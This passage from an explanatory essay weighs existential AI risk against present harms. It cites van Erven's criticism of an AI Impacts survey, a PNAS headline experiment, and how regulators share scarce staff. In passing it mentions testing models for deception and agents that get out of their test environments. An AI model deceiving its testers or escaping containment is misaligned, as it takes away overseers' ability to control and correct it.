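Some researchers would reject the whole ranking. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, says he regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey and objects that it emphasises "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen. He also thinks people use such ideas to hide more ordinary and more urgent problems. Grace replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them.

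Van Erven's complaint about mechanisms is fair and is a good reason to study the routes separately. His other complaint also has some merit. Biased decisions, fraud and invasions of privacy already have victims, so nobody has to argue about whether they are possible. A company may also prefer to discuss a hypothetical superintelligence rather than a product it has already sold. Agencies that learn to investigate a biased loan system will also be better prepared to investigate something worse.

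Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. Across three experiments, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, 10,800 people read news headlines about AI. Some headlines described catastrophic risks, and others described immediate harms or benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, they were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

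This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which the public has a fixed amount of worry. But it doesn't rule out a shortage of other resources, such as parliamentary hearings and inspectors' time. An inspector can't test a model for deception and investigate a bank at the same time. The evidence also comes from headlines that people read once, so it can't show how years of lobbying affect a budget.

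How much the two concerns compete depends on who is doing the work. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought that developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators had most of the responsibility for dealing with AI's risks. These bodies have different jobs, so a defence ministry doesn't take staff from a consumer regulator when it decides how many officers must command a fleet of drones. The two concerns compete most in new AI offices with broad duties and few staff. If such an office can add only one team, one that investigates real incidents, from wrongly refused loans to agents that get out of their test environments, would serve both sides better than one that only writes scenarios.
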